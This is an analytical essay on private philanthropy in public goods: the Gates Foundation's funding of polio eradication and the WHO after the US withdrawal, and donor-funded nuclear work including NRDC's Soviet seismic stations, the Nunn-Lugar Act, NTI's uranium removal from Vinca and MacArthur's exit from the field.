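Polio is a viral disease that mostly affects young children and can paralyse them for life. The campaign that the Assembly voted for in 1988 became the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of the WHO, UNICEF, the service club Rotary International, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Gavi and the Gates Foundation. In 2020 the foundation paid for about 35 percent of the initiative's budget, according to *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems’ resilience*.

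The world had about 350,000 polio cases a year when the eradication campaign began. The campaign has since eradicated two of the three wild strains of the virus and prevented about 20 million cases of paralysis, at a cost of slightly over $18 billion, according to *Polio‐philanthropy in Africa*. Wild poliovirus paralysed 6 people in 2021, 99 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. All the 2024 and 2025 cases were in Pakistan or Afghanistan. Africa has been officially free of the wild virus since 2020.

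These figures leave out a problem that the campaign created. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread from child to child where few people are immune and, after many months, can regain the ability to paralyse. These vaccine-derived strains now paralyse more people than the wild virus does, many of them in Africa. In *From The Heart Of A Doctor*, Shetty (2026) describes an Africa free of all polio as within reach, but only if governments make it a priority.

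The foundation sometimes tied its money to results. Nigeria had over half of the world's polio cases in 2012 and borrowed from Japan in 2014 to fight the disease. According to *NEWS* (2018), a digest in the *Journal of Global Health*, the foundation agreed to repay $76 million of this debt if Nigeria reached more than 80 percent vaccination coverage in at least one round a year, in very high-risk areas across 80 percent of its local government areas. Nigeria did so, and it reported no new cases in 2017. The government would otherwise have had to repay the loan itself, which gave it a reason to make sure that vaccinators reached those areas.

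The argument for spending so much on polio, which now has so few cases, is that an eradicated disease needs no more spending, as with smallpox, whereas a nearly eradicated one can come back. The WHO has estimated that giving up on polio could lead to as many as 200,000 cases a year within a decade. But the argument depends on eventual eradication, and the original target date was 2000. If eradication never happens, the donors will have paid for very good control of a disease that they must keep controlling.

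The vaccination record is stronger because it does not depend on reaching a final target. The foundation helped create Gavi in 2000 with a first pledge of $750 million, and *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries* (2025) describes the foundation's influence on global governance as by far the most marked of any large foundation. Gavi pools money from governments and private donors and uses its size to negotiate lower vaccine prices. It estimates that it has helped vaccinate more than a billion children and prevented more than 18 million deaths. Some of those children would have received vaccines anyway, but many countries were too poor to buy the newer vaccines at the prices manufacturers charged before Gavi.

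Gavi is also better prepared than the WHO for donors to leave. Nearly every country it supports must pay part of the cost of its vaccines, and this share grows as the country becomes richer, until the country pays the full cost. The rule resembles Wickliffe Rose's insistence that counties vote money for their own dispensaries, except that the payments Gavi requires start very small, so even a poor government can afford them.

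### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had supplied nearly a fifth of the WHO's budget, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* (2026). In 2024–25 it paid for 34 percent of the WHO's emergency work, about half of its tuberculosis programmes and 75 percent of its work on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases.

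The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It expected its staff to fall from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026. It merged its 67 headquarters departments into 36 and stopped leading tuberculosis and newborn health trials, though it still sets standards for how others should run them. The United States also left without paying its dues, and it accounted for three-quarters of the dues unpaid in 2025. Another 46 countries failed to pay in full or on time.

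The withdrawal made the Gates Foundation the WHO's largest single funder without the foundation giving any more. Before this happened, Lawrence Gostin, a scholar of health law, told Devex that it would be "transformational". So far it has changed the ranking of donors more than what the WHO can do, because the foundation's grants do not cover the same work as the lost funding. Its grants to the WHO for sexually transmitted infections averaged less than $10 million a year between 2000 and 2024, too little to replace three-quarters of the budget for that work.

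The foundation has never offered to fill the gap. Undark (2025), a science magazine, reported that both the foundation and independent experts thought it could not. The foundation's grants outside the WHO, for HIV, malaria and other diseases, are typically smaller than the American government's former programmes. Salim Abdool Karim, who directs an AIDS research centre in South Africa and advises the foundation on science, said that South Africans regard its money "very much as a supplement" to their basic research.

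Other governments replaced part of the money. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a 20 percent rise in dues, the second in two years. At the same meeting China committed $50 million a year, and Mongolia and Cambodia made their first voluntary contributions, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*. They joined 42 other first-time donors, seven of them low-income countries. China also made a larger promise of $500 million for 2025 to 2030, and Switzerland, the WHO's host, pledged another $80 million. By May 2026 the funding gap for 2026–27 had fallen from $1.79 billion to $1.05 billion, mostly because the WHO had cut so many jobs.

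Several of the richest governments were cutting funding too, so the American departure can't be said to have prompted governments to take responsibility. Britain ended its direct funding of the polio programme and now sends money through the WHO and Gavi. Germany reduced its polio contribution by 19 percent, and its draft budget for 2027 cuts global health again while raising its WHO dues only slightly, according to *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). German legislators were contesting the plan in August.

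The polio programme has responded by concentrating on the places at highest risk and preparing to postpone its latest eradication target, 2029. Global Health NOW's *UK Cuts Imperil Polio Eradication* (2026) lists recent contributions from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and the European Investment Bank, and notes that the Gates Foundation still matches certain donations. Matching is one of the clearest ways for a foundation to try to attract public money, because a government that gives nothing also forfeits the foundation's share. Britain and Germany made their cuts while such offers were open, so matching evidently does not work on a government that has decided to spend less on aid.

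### A donor with a closing date

The Gates Foundation plans to spend up to $200 billion before closing in 2045, decades earlier than its founders first intended. That averages about $10 billion a year, and the 2026 budget is $9 billion. Yearly totals for new grants are lower and more erratic. The foundation awarded $4.5 billion in 2025, down from $5.4 billion in 2024 (Si, 2026, *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025*). Grants can take several years to pay out, so the fall does not mean that the foundation is already winding down.

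Governments therefore have almost 20 years to prepare, far longer than Rockefeller's board gave Arkansas. They have known for some time that polio money would be the hardest to replace. The polio teams that donors set up in poor countries also did other work, and in 2017 the Assembly noted "with great concern" how heavily the WHO relied on funding from the polio programme. It asked for a plan to protect the staff and laboratories once that funding declined. A 2022 review found that fragmented and unpredictable funding was still a major obstacle. Even the plan for moving countries off polio money, which covers essential functions such as disease surveillance, depends almost entirely on outside donors.

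Even if member states meet the target for the planned rise in dues in full, the foundation could still be paying for most of the WHO's polio work. The target is for dues to cover half of the base budget, and polio eradication has a separate budget. To reduce the foundation's share, member states would have to move the polio work into the base budget or pay for it directly, and the British and German cuts suggest they are unlikely to do either.

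The WHO is also looking for more private money. In 2020 it helped set up the WHO Foundation, a separate body that raises money from companies and rich individuals whom the WHO may not approach directly. The foundation's leaders promised money that would be as flexible and predictable as possible, according to *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, a 2025 study of how openly the foundation names its donors.

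In late 2026 the WHO has fewer staff and is dealing with one of the worst Ebola outbreaks on record, in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. It declared an international emergency on 17 May, after support for its contingency fund for emergencies had fallen more than 30 percent in a year. The emergency was still in force in November, and cases had more than doubled in three months, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026). Gavi is also short of money. It raised a little over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for 2026–2030, after the US health secretary said the United States would stop contributing. *Gavi at Crossroads* (Patnaik, 2026) still reported a funding crisis on 25 November. The candidates to lead the WHO held their first public forum that month, and member states will choose a new director-general by May 2027.

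## Nuclear weapons: privately paid monitoring, research and clean-up, 1986–2010

Private donors who paid for nuclear monitoring, research and clean-up between 1986 and 2010 spent much less than the Gates Foundation has spent on the WHO's polio work. Governments eventually took over most of the cost, whereas they have left much of the polio work to the foundation for about 25 years. The nuclear donors' work was also closer to regulation than health philanthropy is. In 1986 it included monitoring near a weapons test site, which required the consent of the government that owned the site.

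### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons only underground. Their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited each test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not approved the treaty, but both governments said they were keeping to the limit. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet tests and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. President Ronald Reagan's administration declined, arguing in part that nobody could verify the halt.

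Verification relied on seismometers, which record the vibrations that an explosion sends through the ground. Analysts convert the size of the signal into a yield with a formula of this kind:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

*M* is the measured magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants that come from past explosions of known size. The bias correction allows for differences between test sites. Hot rock under Nevada weakens the vibrations more than the rock under Kazakhstan, where the main Soviet site was, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. Analysts who applied the Nevada formula to a 1965 test in Alaska got 300 kilotons, although the announced yield was 80.

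In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials used a correction about half as large as the evidence supported and accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Paine worked for the group behind the 1986 project, so he was not a neutral observer. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found no technical basis for the accusation.

Stations inside the Soviet Union could have settled much of this argument. From abroad, analysts relied on one type of wave, and 95 percent of their estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, an uncertainty factor of 2. Nearer stations could also make good use of waves that travel along the surface and through the earth's crust. If the errors of the different methods are independent, the combined factor is:

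*F* = e^(ln *K* / √*Z*)

*K* is the factor for each method and *Z* is the number of methods. Three methods with a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5, which narrows the range to 100–225 kilotons.

In 1979 the US government proposed such a station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet side accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had sent troops into Afghanistan, and the US government decided that its new controls on exporting technology ruled out supplying the equipment.

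Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, revived the idea. He first thought of placing seismometers only around the Nevada site, but proposed stations in both countries because he expected nobody to fund a scheme that seemed to favour the Soviet Union. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986 he won over Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an old friend of Gorbachev's. On 28 May NRDC and the Academy agreed to set up three stations around each country's main test site.

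NRDC raised the money quickly. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran recalls getting half a million dollars from each of three foundations at a single donors' meeting in New York. The backers included the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the W. Alton Jones Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, which has since withdrawn from nuclear work. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first-year cost at $2.4 million and called the project the largest NRDC had ever undertaken.

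Velikhov had signed without all the permissions he needed, and some members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, strongly opposed the project. When the American team reached Moscow in July with 20 tons of equipment, Soviet officials would not let it travel to the test area. Cochran and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear tests. After that, the team could set up its first instruments at Karkaralinsk, about 180 kilometres from the test site.

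Access was voluntary and came on the condition that the seismologists not record tests, so they could show that monitoring would work but not carry it out. The condition mattered little at first because the Soviet Union was not testing, but it resumed testing in February 1987.

### The visa dispute and the House vote

Soviet seismologists were due to help choose the American sites in November 1986. The Reagan administration would let them visit the sites only if they also watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method that measures yield with an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. Reagan had been offering the Soviet government a CORRTEX demonstration since April, as a step towards stricter checks under the 1974 treaty. The Soviet side replied that this was the wrong delegation for that purpose, and NRDC chose the sites without the Soviet seismologists.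 The two sides later resolved the dispute, and Velikhov came to Nevada with a delegation.

CORRTEX could measure only tests that the other side had announced, because a hole had to be drilled for it beforehand, so it could not help police a complete ban. Some officials apparently liked it for that reason. In 1988 Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote that opponents of further limits saw the method's weaknesses as virtues, since time spent on it would hold off demands for a ban.

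The project had more effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986, about a month after the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for one year from January 1987. Representative Edward Markey displayed the first recording from Kazakhstan on the House floor that day. The House had never before passed a binding moratorium on testing. NRDC gave its project much of the credit, because moderates such as Les Aspin thought it might signal a real change in Soviet attitudes to verification. This is plausible, although NRDC had an interest in saying so. The moratorium never became law, because House and Senate negotiators dropped it days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland in October.

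### How the government took over the stations

NRDC had sought the US government's involvement from the start and wanted to hand the project over to it. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, which would have continued the work at public expense. The White House rejected the proposal but also complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

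The government took over anyway, with less publicity. In April 1988 the Geological Survey and IRIS, a consortium of American universities, started an official Joint Seismic Program with the Soviet Academy. Paine, then an aide to Senator Ted Kennedy, drafted legislation that put the US Air Force in charge of NRDC's own project and its funding. According to Cochran, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, whose scientists had been running the stations for NRDC, continued the work for the Air Force for another year or two. This let the donors leave without the project losing its trained staff.

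By 1993 the joint programme had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union and was installing seven more. Van der Vink and Paine trace the programme to the NRDC agreement, which had shown that the Soviet Union would now accept foreign instruments on its territory. That precedent probably mattered more than the data. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty in September 1990, with new rules that allowed each side to take measurements at the other's test site.

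A complete ban took longer. Congress ordered a conditional end to American testing in 1992, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It is still not in force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. The stations revived support in Congress for a ban, according to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). Van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification had never been the main obstacle, and that successive administrations wanted to go on testing. If so, a private demonstration of verification could remove an excuse for testing but could not make the administration change its policy.

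Nobody elected NRDC to make agreements with the Soviet Academy, and Cochran says that Velikhov was using the Americans to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness. But the US government had some power over the project. Before the Moscow workshop, Cochran and NRDC's chairman briefed the deputy secretary of state, who neither endorsed the project nor told them not to go. The administration also controlled the visas and used them as leverage. NRDC was more accountable to the two governments than to the American public, though the public could read about the project on the front pages.

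### Foundation research and the Nunn–Lugar Act, 1991

In 1991 the Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, and its government was losing control of the country after a failed coup in August. Storing and dismantling the weapons safely would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Foundations had paid people for years to study the problem, but they did not offer to fund the work itself.

The Carnegie Corporation began funding research on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years, which paid for much of the later work on what the researchers called cooperative security. Carnegie also funded a Harvard study under Ashton Carter, published in 1991. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* described how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons could break down if the country fell apart, and recommended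 an American aid programme to secure the weapons.

A similar plan had just failed in Congress. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the Senate and House armed services committees, had proposed spending defence money on humanitarian aid, weapons dismantling and other purposes, such as housing for Soviet officers. They withdrew the plan on 13 November because the White House gave them little support and many members saw it as foreign aid.

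Six days later David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter and two other researchers to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican. Carter presented his findings, then stayed to draft a bill with three of the senators' aides. On 21 November he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to provide $500 million. President George H. W. Bush signed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, usually called the Nunn–Lugar Act, on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

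### Would Congress have acted anyway?

Carnegie Corporation of New York has claimed much of the credit for the Nunn-Lugar Act. Its *Investments in Nuclear Security* states that the Harvard study "led to the development of" the act. The historian Benjamin Soskis examined this claim in his *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) and reached a more limited conclusion.

His evidence that the foundations made a difference starts with the failed Nunn–Aspin plan, which he treats as a rough control. Congress would not accept that plan, but it passed a bill with many of the same provisions a few weeks later. In between, senators heard Carter's briefing, and several who had opposed the first plan supported the second. Nunn and Lugar called this the most abrupt change of opinion they had seen in the Senate. Carnegie and MacArthur had also spent years bringing senators and researchers together at seminars, so the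 people involved already knew and trusted each other.

Soskis cites a lot of evidence against this. Nunn had gone to Moscow after the August coup, met Gorbachev and returned convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under central control. In a book with the Stanford researcher William Perry, Carter himself wrote that the two senators had worried about loose nuclear weapons long before the Soviet Union broke up, and that their aides were already working on a similar scheme when he arrived to brief them. A former Harvard colleague of Carter's said that Carter had not gone to the meeting to pitch a particular programme.

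Soviet officials had also asked for help directly. Four Soviet visitors came to Washington between late October and mid-November. One of them, Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister responsible for atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its warheads. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the act. Soskis accepts that the visitors conveyed the urgency, but doubts the claim that they persuaded the senators to present the bill as national security instead of aid, because American researchers were already making that argument.

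He concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, "but almost undoubtedly not as fast". He thinks the delay could have left some nuclear material insecure. He leaves other questions open, including how much of the study's content reached the bill, whether the researchers could have done the work with their universities' money, and how to divide the credit among the foundations.

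This seems about right, but the failed plan is an imperfect control because several things changed within about a fortnight. Besides the briefing, Nunn gained a Republican partner, dropped some of the most contentious spending and heard from Soviet visitors between the two attempts. Private groups were also involved in the Soviet visits, however, so counting the Soviet warnings as an entirely separate cause understates what those groups did. Cochran says that NRDC staff took Mikhailov round Congress that October, after a workshop that NRDC had organised with the Federation of American Scientists.

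### What the act achieved

The programme was first funded with $400 million transferred from the Pentagon's operating accounts. In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Congress should stop funding it. Cato said the programme had achieved very little and had become a Pentagon bureaucracy that spent money on things like retraining defence industries and housing former officers. Congress had added these purposes after Nunn and Lugar visited Russia and Ukraine in March 1992, on a trip that Carnegie helped to pay for. Cato also argued that American money eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed resources for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons.

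The programme's later results answer the first objection. By Lugar's count, it had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines by December 2009. But Cato's criticism weakens Soskis's argument about speed. If the programme delivered little in its first few years, passing the act a few months earlier did less to secure weapons than the dates suggest.

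The second objection, that outside money may have replaced Russia's own spending, is harder to dismiss. Russia may have been like the fireworks ministry that cuts its own inspection budget when a donor offers to pay. We cannot tell from the number of warheads destroyed how many Russia would have destroyed at its own expense. Mikhailov's plea suggests that it would have destroyed few, although he was asking for money at the time. The objection applies less to work outside Russia. In 1994 the programme helped to remove about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, and Russia had not planned to pay for that removal.

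The foundations were partly accountable because the 16 senators at the breakfast could have declined to act, Congress had to approve the money, and critics such as Cato could ask it to stop. But the foundations' ties to government were very close. A foundation president organised the meeting, and his grantee helped to draft the bill. In the Clinton administration, that grantee became an assistant secretary of defence responsible for the programme, and Perry became secretary of defence. This was about as involved in legislation as a private foundation can safely get under the tax rules on lobbying, and it gave the researchers influence that people without a patron did not have.

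### Uranium at Vinca, 2002

After leaving the Senate, Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in January 2001 with Ted Turner, the founder of CNN. NTI is a private charitable foundation that works to reduce nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Its founders were worried about several places, including the Vinca Institute of Nuclear Sciences, on the edge of Belgrade in what was then Yugoslavia.

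Vinca had 48 kilograms of unused reactor fuel made of highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which at least 20 percent of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At Vinca the share was 80 percent. The 48 kilograms were barely enough for one simple bomb, though the US government estimated they were enough for two and a half bombs of a more advanced design. Unused fuel is only slightly radioactive, so a thief could have carried it away without special protection. The site had few armed guards, and in the 1990s its director had let underpaid staff clock in and then leave for second jobs.

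The institute also had about 2.4 tons of spent fuel, some of it in a decaying storage pool. Yugoslav officials worried more about this fuel than about the HEU, and they would not give up the HEU without help with the fuel.

The State Department spent about $2 million on the HEU, including $720,000 for Yugoslavia and the fees of the Russian institutes that transported and processed the fuel. Paying for the clean-up was harder because Congress generally barred agencies from spending non-proliferation money on anything that looked environmental, according to RFE/RL (2002), an American-funded broadcaster. The programmes covered material, people and facilities that could produce weapons, and most of the spent fuel did not qualify.

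In July 2001 Debra Cagan, the State Department official in charge of the project, asked NTI for $5 million and wanted an answer within a week. Turner first asked, "Why can't the government pay for this?" Nunn explained, and NTI agreed in five days. It was the largest grant NTI had made.

In February 2002 American negotiators spent two days in Belgrade trying unsuccessfully to buy the HEU. A few days later Laura Holgate, an NTI vice-president, secured an agreement in principle by promising the Serbian science minister money to help with the spent fuel. NTI had no expertise in nuclear clean-up and worried about liability, so it paid through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The IAEA added about $2 million of its own.

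Early on 22 August 2002, three convoys, two of them decoys, left the institute guarded by 1,200 armed police and soldiers. A Russian plane flew the highly enriched uranium to Russia, where a nuclear institute was to dilute it into ordinary reactor fuel.

### Did the government really lack the authority?

In its announcement the day after the flight, NTI (2002) said it normally stayed out of work that was "inherently the responsibility of government". It presented Vinca as consistent with this policy because the United States had no authority to help with spent fuel and NTI had filled only that gap. Nunn used the occasion to ask Congress to give the administration more flexibility.

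Some officials later contradicted this account to Philipp Bleek, then a graduate student at Harvard, who interviewed many of the participants for *Project Vinca* (2003). The State Department had paid for the HEU from a special fund that can be spent despite "any other provision of law", and these officials said it could have covered the clean-up too. They had not wanted to use a small fund for environmental work, set a precedent or risk objections in Congress. One official said the government could "absolutely" have done the job, but was unlikely to have done it in time.

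The evidence therefore suggests that the government had the legal power but not the will. NTI's rule depends on somebody finding out what a government cannot do. NTI asked for a convincing explanation, but the explanation came from the official who wanted the money. A donor with such a rule would do better to get the legal position in writing from a department's lawyers, or from Congress, before paying.

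The dispute also made reform harder. At a meeting with congressional staff in the autumn of 2002, senior officials from two departments said they already had all the authority and money they needed. Holgate was "absolutely flabbergasted". Bleek thought such statements had hampered NTI's efforts to persuade Congress to widen the law. Because NTI's grant had solved the immediate problem, NTI could no longer point to a failed negotiation as evidence against the officials. In this way the grant mildly crowded out rule-making, an effect that is very difficult to detect.

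Accountability was mixed. Yugoslavia could refuse the deal and bargained hard for better terms, and the IAEA supervised how NTI's money was spent. But the negotiators kept the plan from the Yugoslav public, both for security reasons and because they feared that public debate would stop it. Two Vinca scientists who objected wrote to newspapers in August, when most of the country was on holiday. In Washington, the executive branch had used private money to get around a limit that Congress had set, or that officials believed it had set. Few members of Congress would have objected to this use, but the executive branch could use the same method for a purpose they opposed.

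### Eight more years for the spent fuel

NTI's $5 million was not enough to clean up Vinca. By late summer 2003 the IAEA had spent only about $500,000 of its own and NTI's money, mostly on equipment and on working out what was in the pool. American officials had promised to organise a donor conference to raise the rest, but a year after the flight they had not held it. They also told Serbia that its spent fuel was not a high priority. "We promised not to run off on them," one of them told Bleek, and he thought that was the only real promise.

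The spent fuel contained about 13 kilograms of HEU, which Bleek thought was probably enough for a sophisticated weapon, though much harder to steal or use. The fuel stayed in place for most of the decade. In April 2008, even after an $8.63 million agreement with the European Commission, the project still needed $25 million, according to UN News' *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead*.

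Funders committed the remaining money in September 2009, when UN News' *Serbia-Russia partnership on nuclear waste will hasten development, UN says* (2009) reported a $25 million agreement to send the fuel to Russia. The table shows who paid, according to the IAEA.

| Payer | Final shipment agreement ($ million) | Repackaging, preparation and other transport costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 11.0 | |
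| United States | 7.0 | |
| Russia | 3.0 | |
| IAEA | 2.9 | |
| Czech Republic | 1.0 | |
| NTI | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| European Community | | 11.1 |

The last shipment reached the Mayak plant in Russia in December 2010. The IAEA put the total cost at about $55 million, of which NTI had paid about 9 percent. The Serbian government said its own budget had covered 60 percent, but that is difficult to reconcile with the table, which leaves at most about 45 percent for Serbia. By either figure, Serbian taxpayers paid several times what NTI did, for a clean-up that Serbian negotiators had hoped to obtain in exchange for the uranium.

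NTI's money was meant to last until a government took over the funding, but none had agreed to do so. The work was completed, and the American government did not need NTI for later removals. In September 2003 it paid to take 14 kilograms of HEU out of Romania, and by 2010 it had a standing programme whose budget included money for the Serbian fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Spent fuel of a research reactor in Vinca shipped to Russia* (2010). An NTI employee said in August 2002 that the organisation was unlikely to take part in such operations again, according to Kerr's *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* (2002). Holgate thought the problem was too big for any private organisation, because as many as 350 research reactors around the world had used HEU.

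NTI's next large offer required governments to commit first. In September 2006 it promised the IAEA $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, to help create a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which fuels power stations but is unsuitable for bombs. Countries could buy from the reserve if a supplier cut them off, so they would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make bomb material. Within two years, the IAEA had to approve the reserve and its member states had to contribute another $100 million in money or fuel. NTI extended the deadline, and a pledge from Kuwait in March 2009 completed the sum, after larger ones from the United States and the European Union. The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, and the first uranium arrived at its site in Kazakhstan in October 2019. The fuel bank needed only one contribution from each government. That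 is much easier to promise than a yearly payment, and Britain and Germany have cut their polio funding despite matching offers.

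## The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear work

Governments took over the seismic stations in the Soviet Union and the removal of uranium from reactor sites because they came to want those jobs done. They have less reason to pay for independent criticism of their own nuclear policies, so that work depends heavily on private donors. For about four decades, the MacArthur Foundation was one of the largest. It paid for research, fellowships and unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, it made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million. In 2021 it told its grantees that it was leaving the field.

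### How much depended on MacArthur

Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, including about $15 million from MacArthur, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). The figures come from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a donor network that Alexandra Toma had led. MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation of New York were the two largest funders. MacArthur supported many of the biggest organisations, but also several that had few other major backers and so were most at risk if it left.

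The average hides large changes from year to year. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question from 2022, gives these totals from the group's funding map:

| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private nuclear grants ($ million) | 45.9 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 49.8 | 33.5 | 27.2 |

The 2021 figure may have been incomplete at the time, because foundations often report their grants late. Even without it, funding fell by 60 percent between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur had announced anything. As a result, $15 million went from less than a fifth of the total in 2018 to 45 percent in 2020. This helps explain why Global Zero's *Consolidation and Redesign* put MacArthur's share at more than half. Global Zero, a disarmament group that had to find other money, also had reason to stress the size of the loss.

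### The decision to leave

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear work one of its four "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited programmes. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and to eliminate existing stocks worldwide. MacArthur expected its grants to produce policy proposals and better contacts between governments, which would help stabilise the system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025. It expected governments to then negotiate an agreement on these materials by 2030.

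The foundation hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to check whether this was happening. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reports that MacArthur had made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million, by June 2020. The evaluators concluded that there was no "line of sight" to the goals for 2025 and 2030, meaning that progress so far did not make success clearly likely.

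The first step of the plan had worked quite well. Grantees had contributed to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to a decision to fund research on running American submarines on uranium unsuitable for bombs. They had also kept unofficial talks going as relations between governments worsened. But the evaluators found little sign that this work was leading to the next step. The United States had left three major agreements, a proposed treaty to stop production of bomb material had stalled, and grantees had struggled to influence senior officials in the Trump administration.

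Gienapp and colleagues did not recommend leaving the field. They thought the political climate, gaps in the foundation's plan or weak data might explain the lack of progress, and they listed several remaining opportunities. They saw no clear path to a stable system by 2025 unless the political situation improved and MacArthur changed its strategy.

MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop all its nuclear grants. By then the foundation had a new president, John Palfrey, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, had left to run another funder, the Ploughshares Fund. We don't know how much these changes mattered, but Belcher's departure may have made the programme easier to close. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) criticised the foundation for ending the work when it could have adjusted its goals.

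Grantees learned of the decision by email in February 2021. "We certainly weren't expecting it," John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. MacArthur published its reasons and the evaluation, which is more than many foundations do. But nobody outside the foundation could make it reconsider, including the organisations that would have to lay off staff.

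### Thirty million dollars of closing grants

MacArthur then spent about $30 million on a final set of grants, which it called the capstone. It made its last grant decisions in June 2022, and the programme's funding ended in 2023. ORS Impact evaluated grants that made up most of the capstone spending, interviewing 68 people over 20 months, and rated progress on a scale from "no" through "some" and "mixed" to "good". The table gives the results from the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

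| Purpose | Grants | Progress | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5 million to 13 grantees | Mixed | Some trainees found jobs in the field, and grantees started 33 new diversity policies |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million to 5 grantees | Some | Grantees built a wider network of researchers, but two years was too short for much new research |
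| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power to limit climate change | $3.1 million to 5 grantees | Some | The two sides talked more, but nuclear energy and nuclear security experts still distrusted each other |
| Support the field's main organisations | $12.8 million to 10 grantees | Good | All of them looked for new money and nearly half found some |

The "good" rating is generous. More than half of the main organisations had found no replacement money, and the evaluators counted any amount the others found as a success. Most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before. These included well-known institutions such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which should find it easier to raise money than a small campaign group would.

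MacArthur withdrew fairly considerately. Grantees had almost three years' notice, and many received multi-year grants that they could spend as they liked. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the programme at MacArthur, reported that one organisation had used such a grant to attract matching money from an individual donor. Another wanted to use its last grant to permanently endow a fellowship. Even so, MacArthur's staff told the evaluators that a foundation should plan concretely for a programme's end from the start.

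### Toma's forecast and what happened

In June 2022 Toma forecast that annual private funding for the field would fall by about $5 million after 2023, to about $42 million. The field would lose MacArthur's $15 million, but a new funder, Longview Philanthropy, was expected to give around $10 million a year. She warned that the damage would be greater than these figures suggested, and predicted with "very high confidence" a large and possibly irreversible loss of experts.

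Cirincione's *Acknowledging Failure* puts the actual total for 2023 at $23 million, citing the Peace and Security Funders Group. That is about $24 million below the earlier average, a gap almost five times as large as Toma had expected. MacArthur's departure can explain at most $15 million of it. The rest must come from other donors giving less than they had in 2014–2020, or from differences in how the group counted grants.

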